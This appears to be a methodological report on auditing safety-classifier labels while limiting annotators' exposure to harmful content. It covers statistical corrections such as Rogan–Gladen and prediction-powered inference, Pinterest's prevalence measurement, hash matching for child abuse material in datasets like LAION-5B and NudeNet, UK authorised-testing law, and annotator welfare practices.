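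The equal split is still useful if the team wants to know how often the "harmful" labels are wrong. With 300 items labeled "harmful", the 10% estimate has a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 5.6 points with 112 items.

To use the general rule, a team needs a rough idea of the error rates before the audit, so it has to read a small pilot sample first. But if people read 50 items from the safe stratum and the true error rate is 2%, they have a 36% chance of finding no errors. If they find none, the estimated spread is zero, and the rule assigns no further reading to the stratum that contains all the missed harm. The team can avoid this by assuming at least a small error rate in every stratum, or by dividing part of the sample equally among the strata before applying the rule to the rest.

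### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Sometimes a team wants to know how much harmful material there is, for instance to work out how many of a classifier's flags will be correct. A language model can label a million items, but its count of harmful ones will be off. The Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests, recovers the true share from the model's two error rates, *a* for harmful items and *b* for safe ones:

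true share = (share labelled harmful − b) / (1 − a − b)

Suppose a model misses 20% of harmful items (a) and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones (b). If it labels 5.9% of all items harmful, the true share is (5.9 − 2)/(100 − 20 − 2) = 5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this correction to language models that grade other models' answers.

People have to label some items to estimate *a* and *b*. The correction assumes that these labels are right and that both rates are the same in the rest of the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 human-labelled pairs of comments from scientific reviews to correct GPT-5.4's labels on 65,704 pairs. GPT-5.4 wrongly matched 3 of the 94 pairs that people considered different, so the estimated *b* was 3.2%, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7%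 to 9%. If the model had matched 10% of all pairs, the corrected share would be about 8%, but the uncertainty in *b* alone means it could be as low as 1% or as high as 11%.

With even fewer labels, the correction can give impossible answers. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the estimate of *b* for one film dataset came from three items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The correction also can't help if the model flags nothing, because the formula then gives zero or less whatever the error rates are. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of customer-service conversations in which people confirmed 23 defects and the model flagged none.

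A weak model makes these problems worse because the correction divides by 1 − a − b. If both error rates, a and b, are 40%, this multiplies any mistake in the inputs by five. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, cites work from epidemiology in which the corrected figure could be further from the truth on average than the raw one.

Fiedler also tested what happens when researchers reuse error rates. Language models graded two chatbots' answers to biology questions, much more accurately for one chatbot than for the other. In one comparison, a correction that used the same error rates for both ranked the worse chatbot first with high confidence. A safety team would take a similar risk if it measured a model's error rates on English forum posts and used them to correct labels on Spanish chat logs.

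### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method needs no separate estimates of *a* and *b*. In Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), *Prediction-Powered Inference*, people label a random sample of the same data, and the researchers use it to measure how far off the model's count is:

estimated share = model's share in the whole dataset − (model's share in the sample − people's share in the sample)

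Suppose people read 600 random items from the dataset of 100,000, in which the model labelled 20% harmful. The model labelled 120 of the 600 harmful. People reject 12 of those labels and find 10 harmful items among the rest, so their count is 118 harmful items. The model's count is too high by 2 in 600, or 0.3 percentage points, so the estimated share of harmful items in the full dataset is 19.7%.

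The 95% margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points. The 600 human labels on their own would give the same estimate with a margin of 3.2 points, because the sample might by chance contain unusually many or few harmful items. Prediction-powered inference removes most of that chance variation, since the model has labelled every item. To reach a margin of 1.5 points without the model's labels, people would have to read about 2,600 items, including almost 400 more harmful ones than in the sample of 600.

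The method works even if the model's errors cluster by topic or wording, as long as people correctly label a random sample of the data in question and the sample is large enough for the usual confidence interval formula to hold. A bad model makes the interval wider but doesn't bias the estimate.

*PPI++* (2023) warns that with poor predictions the interval can be wider than one from the human labels alone. When harm is rare, this can happen even with a fairly good model. If 1% of items are harmful and the model has the same error rates as before (a = 20%, b = 2%), it makes more than twice as many mistakes as there are harmful items, and the interval is about 1.5 times as wide as with human labels alone. *PPI++* fixes this by giving the model's labels a weight between 0, which ignores them, and 1, which is the original method. The best weight in this example is about 0.29, which makes the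 interval only 12% narrower than with human labels alone. The model therefore saves people much less reading when harm is rare.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the methods when people label a random part of the data. They proved that with large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the model is perfect. They also estimated how often users preferred one chatbot to another, using human votes on a tenth of the conversations and a language model's verdicts on the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, Rogan–Gladen's 90% intervals for this share were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, compared with 0.27 to 0.30 for *PPI++*.

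But each estimate used only 41 to 49 human votes, and the standard formula applied to those votes alone gives an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The language models agreed so poorly with users that their verdicts added nothing. A team should always also calculate the interval from the human labels alone, to check whether the model is helping.

Rogan–Gladen is still useful when a team can't label a random sample of every new dataset but has reliable estimates of error rates from similar data. Both methods correct only the total. They don't show which labels are wrong, so they can't be used to correct individual items in the training data.

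### Pinterest's daily measurements

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of each day's views that go to content that breaks a given policy. A language model labels 10,000 to 100,000 sampled items a day for each policy, which lets the company detect changes of about 5% to 6.5% in the weekly share. Human reviewers used to take days or weeks to make each measurement, so Pinterest measured only monthly or quarterly.

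The system is more likely to select an item if many people saw it and if an existing safety classifier gives it a high risk score. Each selected item is then weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, so an item ten times as likely to be drawn counts a tenth as much. This keeps the estimate unbiased even if the risk scores are inaccurate. In a simulation, severely degraded scores made the interval 63% wider but shifted the estimate by 0.2%.

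Using risk scores increased the share of violations in Pinterest's samples by 6 to 11 times. This improves precision up to a point, but relying on the scores too heavily reduces it. In the simulation, raising the scores to the fourth power increased the share of violations in the sample from 1.9% to 20%, but made the interval 2.9 times as wide because a few items that were unlikely to be selected received very large weights. People labelling that sample would have seen ten times as much harmful material.

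Before a measurement goes live, Pinterest compares the model's labels with the majority verdict of three people. Afterwards, reviewers label a random subset of the daily sample, so the subset has the same risk weighting. They read far fewer items than a fully human process would require, but a larger share of those items breaks the rules than in a sample weighted only by views.

False alarms can distort the measurements most. If 0.1% of views go to violating content and the model finds 90% of it but also flags 0.1% of harmless content, the measured rate is 0.19%, almost twice the true one. The missed violations alone would lower the measured rate by only a tenth. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure but applies the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

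By the rule of three, showing that a false-alarm rate is below 0.01% requires checking 30,000 harmless items without finding a single false alarm, which is tedious but not distressing. The alternative is to read only what the model flags. In a simple random sample of 100,000 views with the error rates above, the model would flag about 190. Reading those would show directly how many were false alarms, but reviewers would see about 90 violations and would not learn how many the model missed.

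Pinterest keeps the actual levels secret, so outsiders can't check them against other evidence. But the simulations, which don't depend on the company's data, support the sampling method.

### How many labels different questions need

Answering some questions about a dataset takes far more human labels than estimating its overall error rate. Yue and Vance found that language models mistake the word "you" for hostility, which created a false trend. They also calculated how many human labels would have exposed that trend. They simulated the labelling on comments that already had crowd labels, so they knew the right answers.

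In the crowd's labels, toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of replies, while in Claude Haiku's it rose by 0.93 points. With 250 human labels, the margin of error was typically 1.34 points, too wide to rule out Haiku's trend. With 1,000 labels, it was 0.54 points, narrow enough to rule it out. Even with 8,000 labels, the margin was 0.16 points, too wide to distinguish the crowd's slight fall from no trend.

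A question about pairs of comments was even harder to answer. The researchers needed 8,000 to 16,000 labels to detect that a model had misjudged how strongly toxic comments attract toxic replies. In 6 of 14 cases on the news comments, 16,000 labels weren't enough.

The Rogan–Gladen correction would have made the false trend steeper. Haiku flagged about 65% of toxic comments and 19% of the others, so the correction divides Haiku's trend by the difference, 0.46, which turns a rise of 0.93 points per level into one of 2.02. The correction assumes that the error rates are the same at every depth, but Haiku raised more false alarms deeper in a discussion.

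*PPI++* does not need that assumption, but with 250 labels its 95% intervals contained the right answer in only 89% of trials on average, and in as few as 55% for some questions. Most of the failures were on questions about how toxicity varies with discussion length. Comments in short discussions strongly influence that answer, and a small random sample contains few of them.

Yue and Vance's method has people label more of the comments that affect the answer most and whose labels are hardest to predict. It uses a tenth of the labels for a pilot and draws at least a tenth of each later batch completely at random, so that a poor prediction can't exclude any kind of comment. Its intervals contained the right answer about 95% of the time, even with 250 labels.

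They acknowledge that giving annotators comments that are likely to be toxic concentrates their exposure to toxic content. Their sampling rule allows a different cost for each comment, but they gave every comment the same cost. A team could assign likely toxic comments a higher cost, as in the stratified audit, and accept a somewhat wider interval.

### Rare harms, subgroups and languages

An overall error rate can hide a much higher one in a small group. If 2% of a dataset is in Swahili, a random sample of 600 items contains about 12 in Swahili. Even if all 12 labels are correct, the error rate in Swahili could be as high as 22%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, similarly applies the rule of three separately to groups such as age bands, because a side effect that nobody in a trial had could still be common in a group with few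 participants.

The team therefore needs a separate sample for each group it wants an estimate for. HaloGuard's policy has 2,940 subcategories, so reading 300 items from each would mean reading 882,000 items, about 70% of its dataset. Most teams will have to choose a few groups where errors would matter most and combine the rest. Pinterest sometimes combines several days of data for rare violations, which makes the estimate more precise but hides changes within that period.

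Sampling each kind of harm separately also exposes readers to more harmful items. Suppose a model labels items as harmful in ten categories, such as threats and self-harm, and 90% of its labels are right. A team that reads 300 items from each category will see 2,700 harmful items, almost ten times as many as in the audit of the whole dataset. With 50 items per category, the team would see 450, and the margin of error for each category would be about 8 percentage points instead of 3.4. That is still precise enough to tell a category with 10% errors from one with 40%.

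These samples can also leave out the most important items, the threats that the model missed. If the team uses the model's labels to find threats, those items will be in the safe stratum, where a sample of a few hundred may contain none of them.

Auditing items by language is easier because a program can usually identify an item's language without judging whether the item is harmful. A random sample in each language contains mostly harmless items if most of the dataset is harmless. The difficulty is finding readers who know both the language and the policy.

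### When the human labels are wrong

All these calculations assume that the human readers are always right. When the model rarely makes errors, the readers' mistakes can outnumber the model's. In the audit of 100,000 labels, people read 300 items labelled safe and judged six of them harmful. If readers mistakenly call 1% of harmless items harmful, about three of those six judgments are wrong, and the estimate of missed harm should be 800 items instead of 1,600. Reading more items would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

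Readers can also overlook errors. If they notice only half, finding none in 300 items shows only that the error rate is below about 2%. Missing half is realistic, since people in the rare-event experiments missed more than half of the positive items.

More careful labelling reduces both kinds of mistake. Dobi and colleagues compared reviewers' verdicts with labels that policy experts had settled, and the majority verdict of three reviewers had an F1 score about 3 points higher than a single reviewer's. But three reviewers triple the exposure per item. A second person who settles only the disagreements between the first reader and the model reads far fewer items, 36 in the example, but doesn't catch errors on which the first reader and the model agree. The second person should therefore also read a random sample of the items on which they agreed.

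The number of people who label each item can change a study's result. In Yue and Vance's data, replies to toxic comments were 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as other replies when the label came from the majority of all available raters, but only 1.63 times as likely when it came from one rater. Random disagreement between single raters makes the association look weaker. A team therefore has to decide how many raters will determine each gold label before it calculates how many labels it needs.

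If the average reader's opinion is good enough, one reader per item makes better use of limited exposure. Yue and Vance found that, compared with error-free labels, intervals were 1.53 times as wide with one rater per comment and 1.16 times as wide with a majority vote of three. But with the same number of readings, three raters per comment can cover only a third as many comments, which widens the interval to about twice the error-free width.

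## Images that staff may not lawfully view

In an ordinary audit, someone on the team is allowed to look at the data. The law usually forbids developers from viewing child sexual abuse material (CSAM), so they depend on a few authorised bodies to inspect it on their behalf.

### Who may look

In the United Kingdom, creating, possessing or distributing these images is a crime, including those made with AI. According to the government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), Ofcom (the communications regulator) and the intelligence agencies have legal defences, and the police keep a database of millions of files from their investigations. According to CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems* (2025), the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity, is one of the few organisations licensed to search for such material online.

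The position in the United States is similar. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory said in an interview that researchers may not search for the images and must report any they come across to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) (Hendrix, 2023, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*). The Canadian Centre for Child Protection may open suspect links and confirm what they contain. In the European Union, data protection law also requires the material to be deleted immediately, according to a statement by LAION (2023), a non-profit that publishes training data. A team in the EU therefore can't keep the images to study its classifier's mistakes.

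A dataset builder can still compare digital fingerprints, pass suspect links to an authorised body, and delete images without viewing them, but can't open an image to check its label. Blurring an image or converting it to greyscale doesn't solve the legal problem, because the builder would still possess it.

### How hash matching works

The main tool is hash matching, which finds copies of images that an authorised body has already examined:

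1. An analyst at the authorised body views an image and confirms that it is illegal.
2. A program converts the image into a hash, a short code that serves as a fingerprint, and the body adds the hash to its list. Nobody can recreate the image from the hash, as Terre des Hommes, a children's charity, explains.
3. The dataset builder's program computes a hash for every image in the dataset in the same way.
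4. The program compares these hashes with the list. The builder removes and reports any matches without opening them.

Cryptographic hashes, such as MD5, find only exact copies, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different code. Perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, give similar codes to images that look alike, so they can find resized copies but occasionally match a harmless picture.

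Neither cryptographic nor perceptual hashes can find an image if no analyst has added any version of it to the list. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 illegal images. Of these, 400 are exact copies of listed images, 200 are altered copies, and the other 400 have no version on the list. Cryptographic hashes will find the 400 exact copies, and perceptual hashes will find at most 600 images. If the builder finds and deletes all 600, a second scan will find nothing, although 400 illegal images remain.

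The UK factsheet acknowledges that scans of travellers' phones detect only images in the police database. AI image generators add to the images these scans miss, because every image they produce is new. The Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026) reports that the charity found more AI-generated child sexual abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

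### LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a dataset of more than 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, each with a caption. LAION distributed the links, and users downloaded the images themselves. The dataset's creators wanted to build it by automated methods alone, according to an article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and hundreds of academic projects used it. It was also a source for the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, as ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports.

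The dataset was public for at least 16 months before LAION withdrew it. The AI Incident Database reproduces an account of a user who flagged a suspicious entry in August 2022. One of the dataset's engineers replied in March 2023 that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway.

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched the dataset systematically with several methods. He started with the images that LAION's classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe and sent their links to PhotoDNA, so Stanford never had to download the images. The Canadian Centre viewed the matches and removed the false ones.

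Thiel then used the confirmed images' embeddings to find hundreds of thousands of similar entries, which he also ran through PhotoDNA. To look for unlisted images, he used a classifier from Thorn, a child safety organisation, and sent its highest-scoring results to the Canadian Centre. Finally, he compared the dataset's existing cryptographic hashes with a list from NCMEC.

Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports hundreds of known abuse images, none of which the researchers viewed. LAION gives Stanford's count of working links to confirmed or likely CSAM as 1,008. That is about one in 5.8 million, so even if a random audit had been legal, people would have had to view about 17 million images for a 95% chance of seeing one.

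The true number was probably higher, and Thiel guessed that it was two to five times what he found. About 30% of the links he checked no longer worked, and some of the missing images may have been available when developers trained their models.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and urged users to delete their copies or remove suspect links. It released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024 (LAION, 2024). The team compared cryptographic hashes of the dataset's images with hashes from three sources and also checked some hashes of the links.

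| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All three, without duplicates | – | 2,236 |

If LAION had used only the Internet Watch Foundation's list, it would have removed 18 links and left the other 2,218. The two charities' lists together account for at most 1,147 matches, so at least 1,089 of the links, almost half, came only from Thiel's much shorter list. Some of these were probably altered copies or new images, and others may have come from NCMEC's list. In *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?*, an online discussion of another LAION dataset, a LAION member doubted that the organisation had access to all of NCMEC's hashes.

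LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says it refutes claims of many thousands of illegal links. The bound covers only links that these lists could match. Many of the links were dead, so the number of working links to known images was probably lower, but nobody knows how many unlisted images remained.

Partly to deal with such images, LAION also deleted about 65 million entries that had a high "unsafe" score and suspicious words in their text, or about 29,000 entries for every suspected link. Thiel had pointed out that if LAION deleted only the suspected links, anyone could compare the old and new versions to get a list of addresses for illegal images. The larger deletion also solved this problem.

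LAION's deletion can't have caught every unlawful image. LAION's log records 92 of Thiel's samples that scored below its cut-off of 0.95. LAION could remove those using their hashes, but an unlisted image with a similar score would have stayed in the dataset. Deleting entries this broadly also removes many lawful images, including some that a safety classifier may need in order to learn the difference between lawful and unlawful images.

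### NudeNet

NudeNet is more directly relevant to safety classifiers because researchers use it to build tools that detect nudity. It contains more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and adult websites. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that image matching and manual review found nearly 680 images in the dataset that the Centre knows or suspects to be abusive or otherwise harmful material involving minors. More than 120 of them show victims who have been identified or are otherwise known to the Centre.

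The website Academic Torrents began offering the dataset in June 2019, about six years before the Centre announced its findings in 2025. More than 250 academic works cited or used the dataset, or used a classifier trained on it. The Centre examined 50 of these works and found that 13 had used the dataset and 29 had used the classifier. It sent Academic Torrents a removal notice, and the images are no longer available there. Their removal from the site doesn't affect copies that people had already downloaded.

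The Centre looked only for abuse images it already knew about, so the dataset may contain more than the 680 it found. Those 680 make up about one in a thousand images in the dataset, a far higher share than Thiel found in LAION-5B. A researcher who audited 600 random images from NudeNet would have had about a 44% chance of opening at least one of them. Teams should therefore run hash matching before anyone looks at a sample of explicit images, and agree in advance whom to contact if an abuse image missing from the hash list appears.

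An audit of label errors might not have revealed the problem either. If the labels record only whether an image is explicit, an image that nobody on the team may lawfully possess can still be labeled correctly.

### Training and testing through authorised bodies

Developers need a classifier to find unlisted images, and training one requires examples. A developer who can't legally hold the images can send training code to an authorised body, which runs it on its own computers and returns the trained model. The developer can also train on lawful images, for instance by building one detector for nudity and another for age and flagging images that trigger both. This avoids handling illegal images during training, but an authorised body still has to test how well the combined detectors work on them.

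In a limited test of this kind during the Stanford investigation, the Canadian Centre reviewed the images that Thorn's classifier had scored highest. The results could show how often the classifier was right about those images, but not how many illegal images it had missed, because nobody reviewed the low-scoring ones. Measuring recall requires a separate set of confirmed illegal images, which the authorised body has to run through the classifier itself.

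How much developers learn from such a test depends on what the body reports. Suppose a classifier detects 900 of 1,000 illegal images. The 90% recall alone doesn't show developers what to fix. But if 100 of the images were low-resolution and the classifier missed 80 of them, its recall was 20% on low-resolution images and 98% on the rest. The body can report that breakdown without showing anyone an image, but only for features it thought to record. Developers who look at the classifier's errors themselves often notice patterns that nobody had planned to measure.

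### Authorised testing in the United Kingdom

To find out whether an image generator's safeguards work, its developers have to try to make it produce illegal images, and they may commit a crime if they succeed. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* (2025), Hanson, a Home Office minister, says that companies therefore can't tell when their safeguards fail or verify that a fix has worked.

On 12 November 2025 the UK government proposed a legal defence for authorised testers, who could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (*New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, 2025). The defence would also cover tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent. The government promised a group of experts to design safeguards against leaks and support testers' wellbeing. Testers will need that support because a successful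 test may produce an image that someone has to assess.

The bill became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April 2026, and the provisions on testing took effect on 29 June. These provisions let the Secretary of State create the defence through regulations, which Parliament has to approve, as Hanson told the Lords in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). A developer has no protection until those regulations are in force and the Secretary of State has authorised that developer under them.

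The Act defines testing as checking whether a technology can create prohibited material, or whether someone made or adapted the technology for that purpose. This definition could cover testing an image generator with its safety classifier switched on. It doesn't obviously cover inspecting the images used to train a classifier, so the labels on those images may remain as hard to check as before.

The Act also permits testing without requiring it, so a developer who expects bad results could choose not to apply. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that campaigners wanted mandatory safeguards.

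### What delegated inspection gains and hides

Delegated inspection requires little viewing, since once an analyst has confirmed that an image is illegal, any team can remove copies of it without anyone seeing it again. Specialists are also likely to label these images better than a developer's staff would, because they know the law and may recognise images from earlier cases.

But the exposure falls on a small group of people. The Internet Watch Foundation confirmed 311,610 reports of child sexual abuse material in 2025, and one report can cover a webpage with many images. A developer who sends an authorised body thousands of poorly chosen candidate images gives these people more to view, so pre-screening matters here too.

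The developers also have to trust labels that they can't check. Some images are hard to judge, and the Canadian Centre had a separate category for people whose age it couldn't determine from the picture. If a dataset combines that category with confirmed abuse, a classifier may learn to flag lawful images of adults. If the dataset leaves it out, the classifier's score won't measure how it handles some of the hardest cases. And if one body labels both the training and test images, the score won't reflect that body's mistakes, just as when one model labels both.

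A second authorised body could check for such mistakes by labelling a random sample without seeing the first body's verdicts. The two bodies could publish how often they agreed and why they differed, since some differences will come from national law rather than error. This would expose a few more specialists to the images but give developers an independent measure of label quality for images they cannot lawfully view.

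## Running and reporting an audit that limits exposure

A team determines most of an audit's exposure before anyone reads an item, when it decides what to sample, how many people will read each item and what they may skip. The steps below are in the order a team would take them. They continue the example in which a model labelled 20,000 of 100,000 items harmful and the other 80,000 safe, and the sample contains 209 "harmful" and 391 "safe" items.

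### Writing the policy

The audit's readers need a written policy with borderline examples. The team needs the original labellers' policy to count label errors, but its own policy is more useful if it wants to train a classifier on the data. The original policy is often unavailable. Bensalem, Rosso and Zitouni (2023), in *Toxic language detection*, reviewed 54 Arabic datasets and found published guidelines for only 11.

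The team can invent its borderline examples or take them from the data. Invented examples expose nobody to harmful text, but they cover only the cases the writers thought of, so the policy's authors should also read a few dozen real items. If two people who know the policy disagree on more than a few of thirty mild items, the policy isn't ready. Two of the Arabic projects used annotators' remarks to improve their guidelines during labelling. That is sensible in a trial run, but changing the guidelines during the audit itself would mean judging the first and last items by different rules.

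### Testing on harmless data

Programmers can see a lot of harmful text while they build and debug a labelling tool. In *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, Kirk, Birhane and colleagues suggest using dummy data until the real data is needed. An audit team could load 600 sentences from cookbooks, attach wrong labels to 30 of them and have a script answer instead of the readers. This would test whether the form hides the model's label, the skip button records a skip, the daily cap ends the shift and the final calculation recovers the planted 5% error rate.

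Cookbook sentences won't reveal every fault, because real posts may be too long for the screen or contain emoji that the form can't display. A few dozen real items that the model scores as clearly harmless should catch most of these problems. If programmers still have to open harmful items to find out why the form fails, the test data is too unlike the real data.

### Sorting and sampling

A model can score each item's likely severity. The team should use these scores to plan who reads what and when, for instance by spreading the worst items across people and days, or by sending some topics only to readers who have agreed to them. The worst items should stay in the audit because their labels would otherwise go unchecked. If readers keep finding severe items in batches that the model rated mild, the team shouldn't rely on the scores to protect anyone.

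The team then draws a random sample from each stratum and saves the list before anyone looks at the items. A reviewer may want to swap out an item that is horrible or hard to judge, but every swap makes the sample less random. Comparing the saved list with the items people read reveals any swaps. If the sample contains exact copies of a text, one reading can count for all of them.

Each day's batch should mix the two strata. Otherwise, readers who see almost only harmless items will soon guess that the model labelled them all safe. They may also be less prepared for the eight or so harmful items in that stratum, a risk Kirk and colleagues warn of when people come across harmful text unexpectedly.

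### Briefing readers and letting them opt out

Qian and colleagues interviewed task designers, some of whom kept their warnings vague because they feared that details would influence people's answers. This matters less in an audit, because the policy already tells readers which kinds of harm to look for. The team can tell readers what they will see and roughly how much of it, and withhold only the model's labels.

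Readers who opt out partway should still receive their pay. One designer told workers they could quit without negative consequences but would forfeit their payment. People who need the money may stay and click through the items without reading them. Another designer noticed that workers who left early never saw the platform's feedback form, so the people most likely to be upset had no chance to say so. A third adapted a survey tool to ask workers who quit why they were leaving.

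One designer found that short, vague answers can be a sign of an inadequate warning. If nobody skips anything, readers may believe that skipping will count against them.

*GENDIS* (2026), a study of YouTube comments about gender from India, Kenya and Nigeria, describes a reasonable minimum of protection for annotators. They received a content warning and could take breaks, choose "unsure" and contact the researchers about distressing items. An audit form should have separate buttons for "unsure" and "skip", because an unclear policy and a distressing item need different remedies.

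### Reading blind, on a schedule

Readers judge each item without seeing the model's label, so that the label can't anchor them. If their agreement with the model suddenly rises, they may be inferring the label, for example from file names.

The team also has to choose how many people read each item. Having one reader per item keeps exposure low, but having two catches more mistakes and shows how often careful people disagree. The sample contains about 196 harmful items. If two people each read the whole sample, with a cap of 50 harmful items a day, each needs about four days, for a total of about eight reader-days. A day's batch of 150 items takes just under two hours at 45 seconds each, so the schedule depends on the cap rather than the length of the working day.

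| Who reads | Readings of harmful items | Reader-days | Most harmful items for one person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One person reads everything | 196 | About 4 | 196 |
| Two people each read everything | 392 | About 8 | 196 |
| Eight people each read a quarter | 392 | About 8 | About 49 |
| One person reads everything; a second reads the items where the first disagreed with the model, and a tenth of the others | About 223 | About 4.5 | 196 |

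With eight readers, total exposure is the same as with two and nobody reads for more than one day, but the team has to train eight people. The last option cuts total exposure by almost half but catches fewer errors.

Nobody knows in advance exactly which items are harmful, so the team has to plan with the model's labels. A batch of 52 items labeled harmful and 98 labeled safe should contain about 49 truly harmful ones. The team can set the form to end the shift once a reader has marked 50 items harmful.

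Kirk and colleagues recommend frequent check-ins during the work, with an anonymous way to give feedback. A reader who becomes much faster, or starts giving nearly every item the same label, may need a break even if they haven't reached the cap.

### Settling disagreements

When two readers disagree, they can discuss the item or a third person can decide. Discussion exposes no one else to the material, but the more confident reader may usually win. A third person brings a fresh judgement and reads only the disputed items, perhaps 60 of the 600. A draft Chinese standard, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2024), assigns annotation, review and arbitration to different people.

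Four of the Arabic datasets exclude items on which annotators disagreed. An audit team should keep such items, because they are probably the most likely to have wrong labels.

The adjudicator should be able to answer "harmful", "safe" or "the policy doesn't settle this". If the third answer is common, the problem is the policy and not the labels. If the adjudicator nearly always sides with the same reader, the other reader may have misunderstood a rule.

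### Correcting the estimate for skipped items

The team weights each stratum by its size and corrects for the readers' error rates if it has measured them. It then has to decide how to count the skipped items. Suppose both readers skipped the same 20 "harmful" items and 4 "safe" ones, and the audit found 21 errors among the remaining "harmful" items and 8 among the remaining "safe" ones.

| How the team counts skipped items | "Harmful" labels that are wrong | "Safe" labels that are wrong | Errors in the whole dataset |
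| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves them out | 11.1% (21 of 189) | 2.1% (8 of 387) | 3.9% |
| All correct | 10.0% (21 of 209) | 2.0% (8 of 391) | 3.6% |
| All wrong | 19.6% (41 of 209) | 3.1% (12 of 391) | 6.4% |

Leaving out the skipped items assumes that their labels are wrong as often as those of the items people read. If readers mostly skipped blatant material that the model had labelled correctly, 3.6% is closer to the true error rate. The second and third rows are the lowest and highest estimates that the skipped items could produce, and both also have sampling error.

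The difference can determine whether a dataset is accepted. The draft Chinese standard rejects a whole batch of safety annotations if more than 5% fail. This dataset would pass if the skipped labels were all correct and fail if they were all wrong.

Each skipped "safe" item widens the range about twice as much as a skipped "harmful" one, because it represents about 205 items in the dataset instead of 96. The team should therefore find a willing reader for the four skipped "safe" items first. If that reader confirms the labels, the upper estimate falls from 6.4% to 5.6%. Skips that cluster in one topic are a warning sign even if the overall range is narrow.

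### Accepting, relabelling or rewriting

Before anyone starts reading, the team should decide what error rate it will accept. Otherwise it may be tempted to raise the limit after seeing the result, or to keep drawing samples until one passes. If the labels are within the limit, the team can accept them and use the measured error rates to adjust the classifier's cut-off.

If one stratum has too many errors, the team can have people relabel it, but how much harmful material they see depends on the stratum. Rereading all 20,000 "harmful" items would correct about 2,000 errors. Readers would see about 18,000 harmful items, or nine for each error corrected, which would take 360 reader-days at 50 harmful items a day. Rereading the 80,000 "safe" items would correct about 1,600 errors and expose readers to only about 1,600 harmful items, or one for each error corrected.

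The "safe" stratum would take about 1,000 hours to read, compared with 250 for the "harmful" one, but most of that reading would be dull rather than distressing. If the errors cluster in one topic or come from one keyword, people can reread and relabel just those items. If the relabelled items still fail a fresh audit, the team may have misjudged the cause of the errors.

Rewriting the policy makes sense if the adjudicator often found that it didn't settle the question. Readers then need to reread only the items the new rule affects, and a fresh sample can show whether they now agree more often. Kirk and colleagues recommend a debrief at the end of a project, where everyone can raise unexpected problems. Readers may know which rule caused disagreements before the team has analysed them.

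### HarmCheck

Kirk and colleagues compare harmful text to the hazardous materials in a chemistry lab, where people follow safety protocols. They group their advice on handling it into five steps: brief the team, check in regularly, limit exposure, provide support and hold a debrief. They also propose HarmCheck, a checklist for documenting these precautions, which has five parts:

- **Risk of harm protocol:** who could be harmed, and how the team protected researchers, annotators and others.
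- **Preview:** whether readers of the paper get a content warning at least a page before any harmful example.
- **Distance:** whether harmful examples look clearly different from the authors' own words.
- **Disclaim:** whether the paper gives the source of harmful text and corrects false claims. This part is optional.
- **Respect:** whether the authors have minimised slurs and removed personal information.

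The checklist is applied to three existing papers, one of which is an audit of an image-text dataset containing pornography and racist slurs. The auditors took turns with the worst material and worked alone so that colleagues and family wouldn't see their screens by accident.

The first part of HarmCheck concerns people who work with the data, and the others cover how to publish examples. The checklist has no questions about how many items people read, how the team chose them or how many labels were wrong, so a team could complete every part without telling the dataset's users whether the labels are reliable. Kirk and colleagues present HarmCheck as a starting point for discussion rather than a compliance form, so a team could reasonably add these questions.

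### What dataset papers disclose

Of the 54 works that Bensalem and colleagues reviewed, five said that annotators were paid and two mentioned emotional support. In one of those two, annotators were warned and could stop at any time. The other reported following published guidance on annotators' well-being. Other teams may have protected their annotators without reporting it, and some used crowdsourcing platforms, so they must have paid them.

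Information about label quality was more common but still incomplete. Twenty-one works described at least one measure to ensure accurate labels, and 15 of those with manual labels reported nothing about agreement between annotators. Only six datasets included every annotator's individual labels, which other researchers need to study the disagreements.

*Web(er) of Hate* found that 14 papers on hate speech datasets reported approval or an exemption from an ethics board. Another 27 discussed ethics without saying whether a board had reviewed the work. Even when a paper reports a review, readers may learn little from it about exposure. All the academic task designers Qian and colleagues interviewed said their ethics boards had exempted their research from the stricter rules for human subjects.

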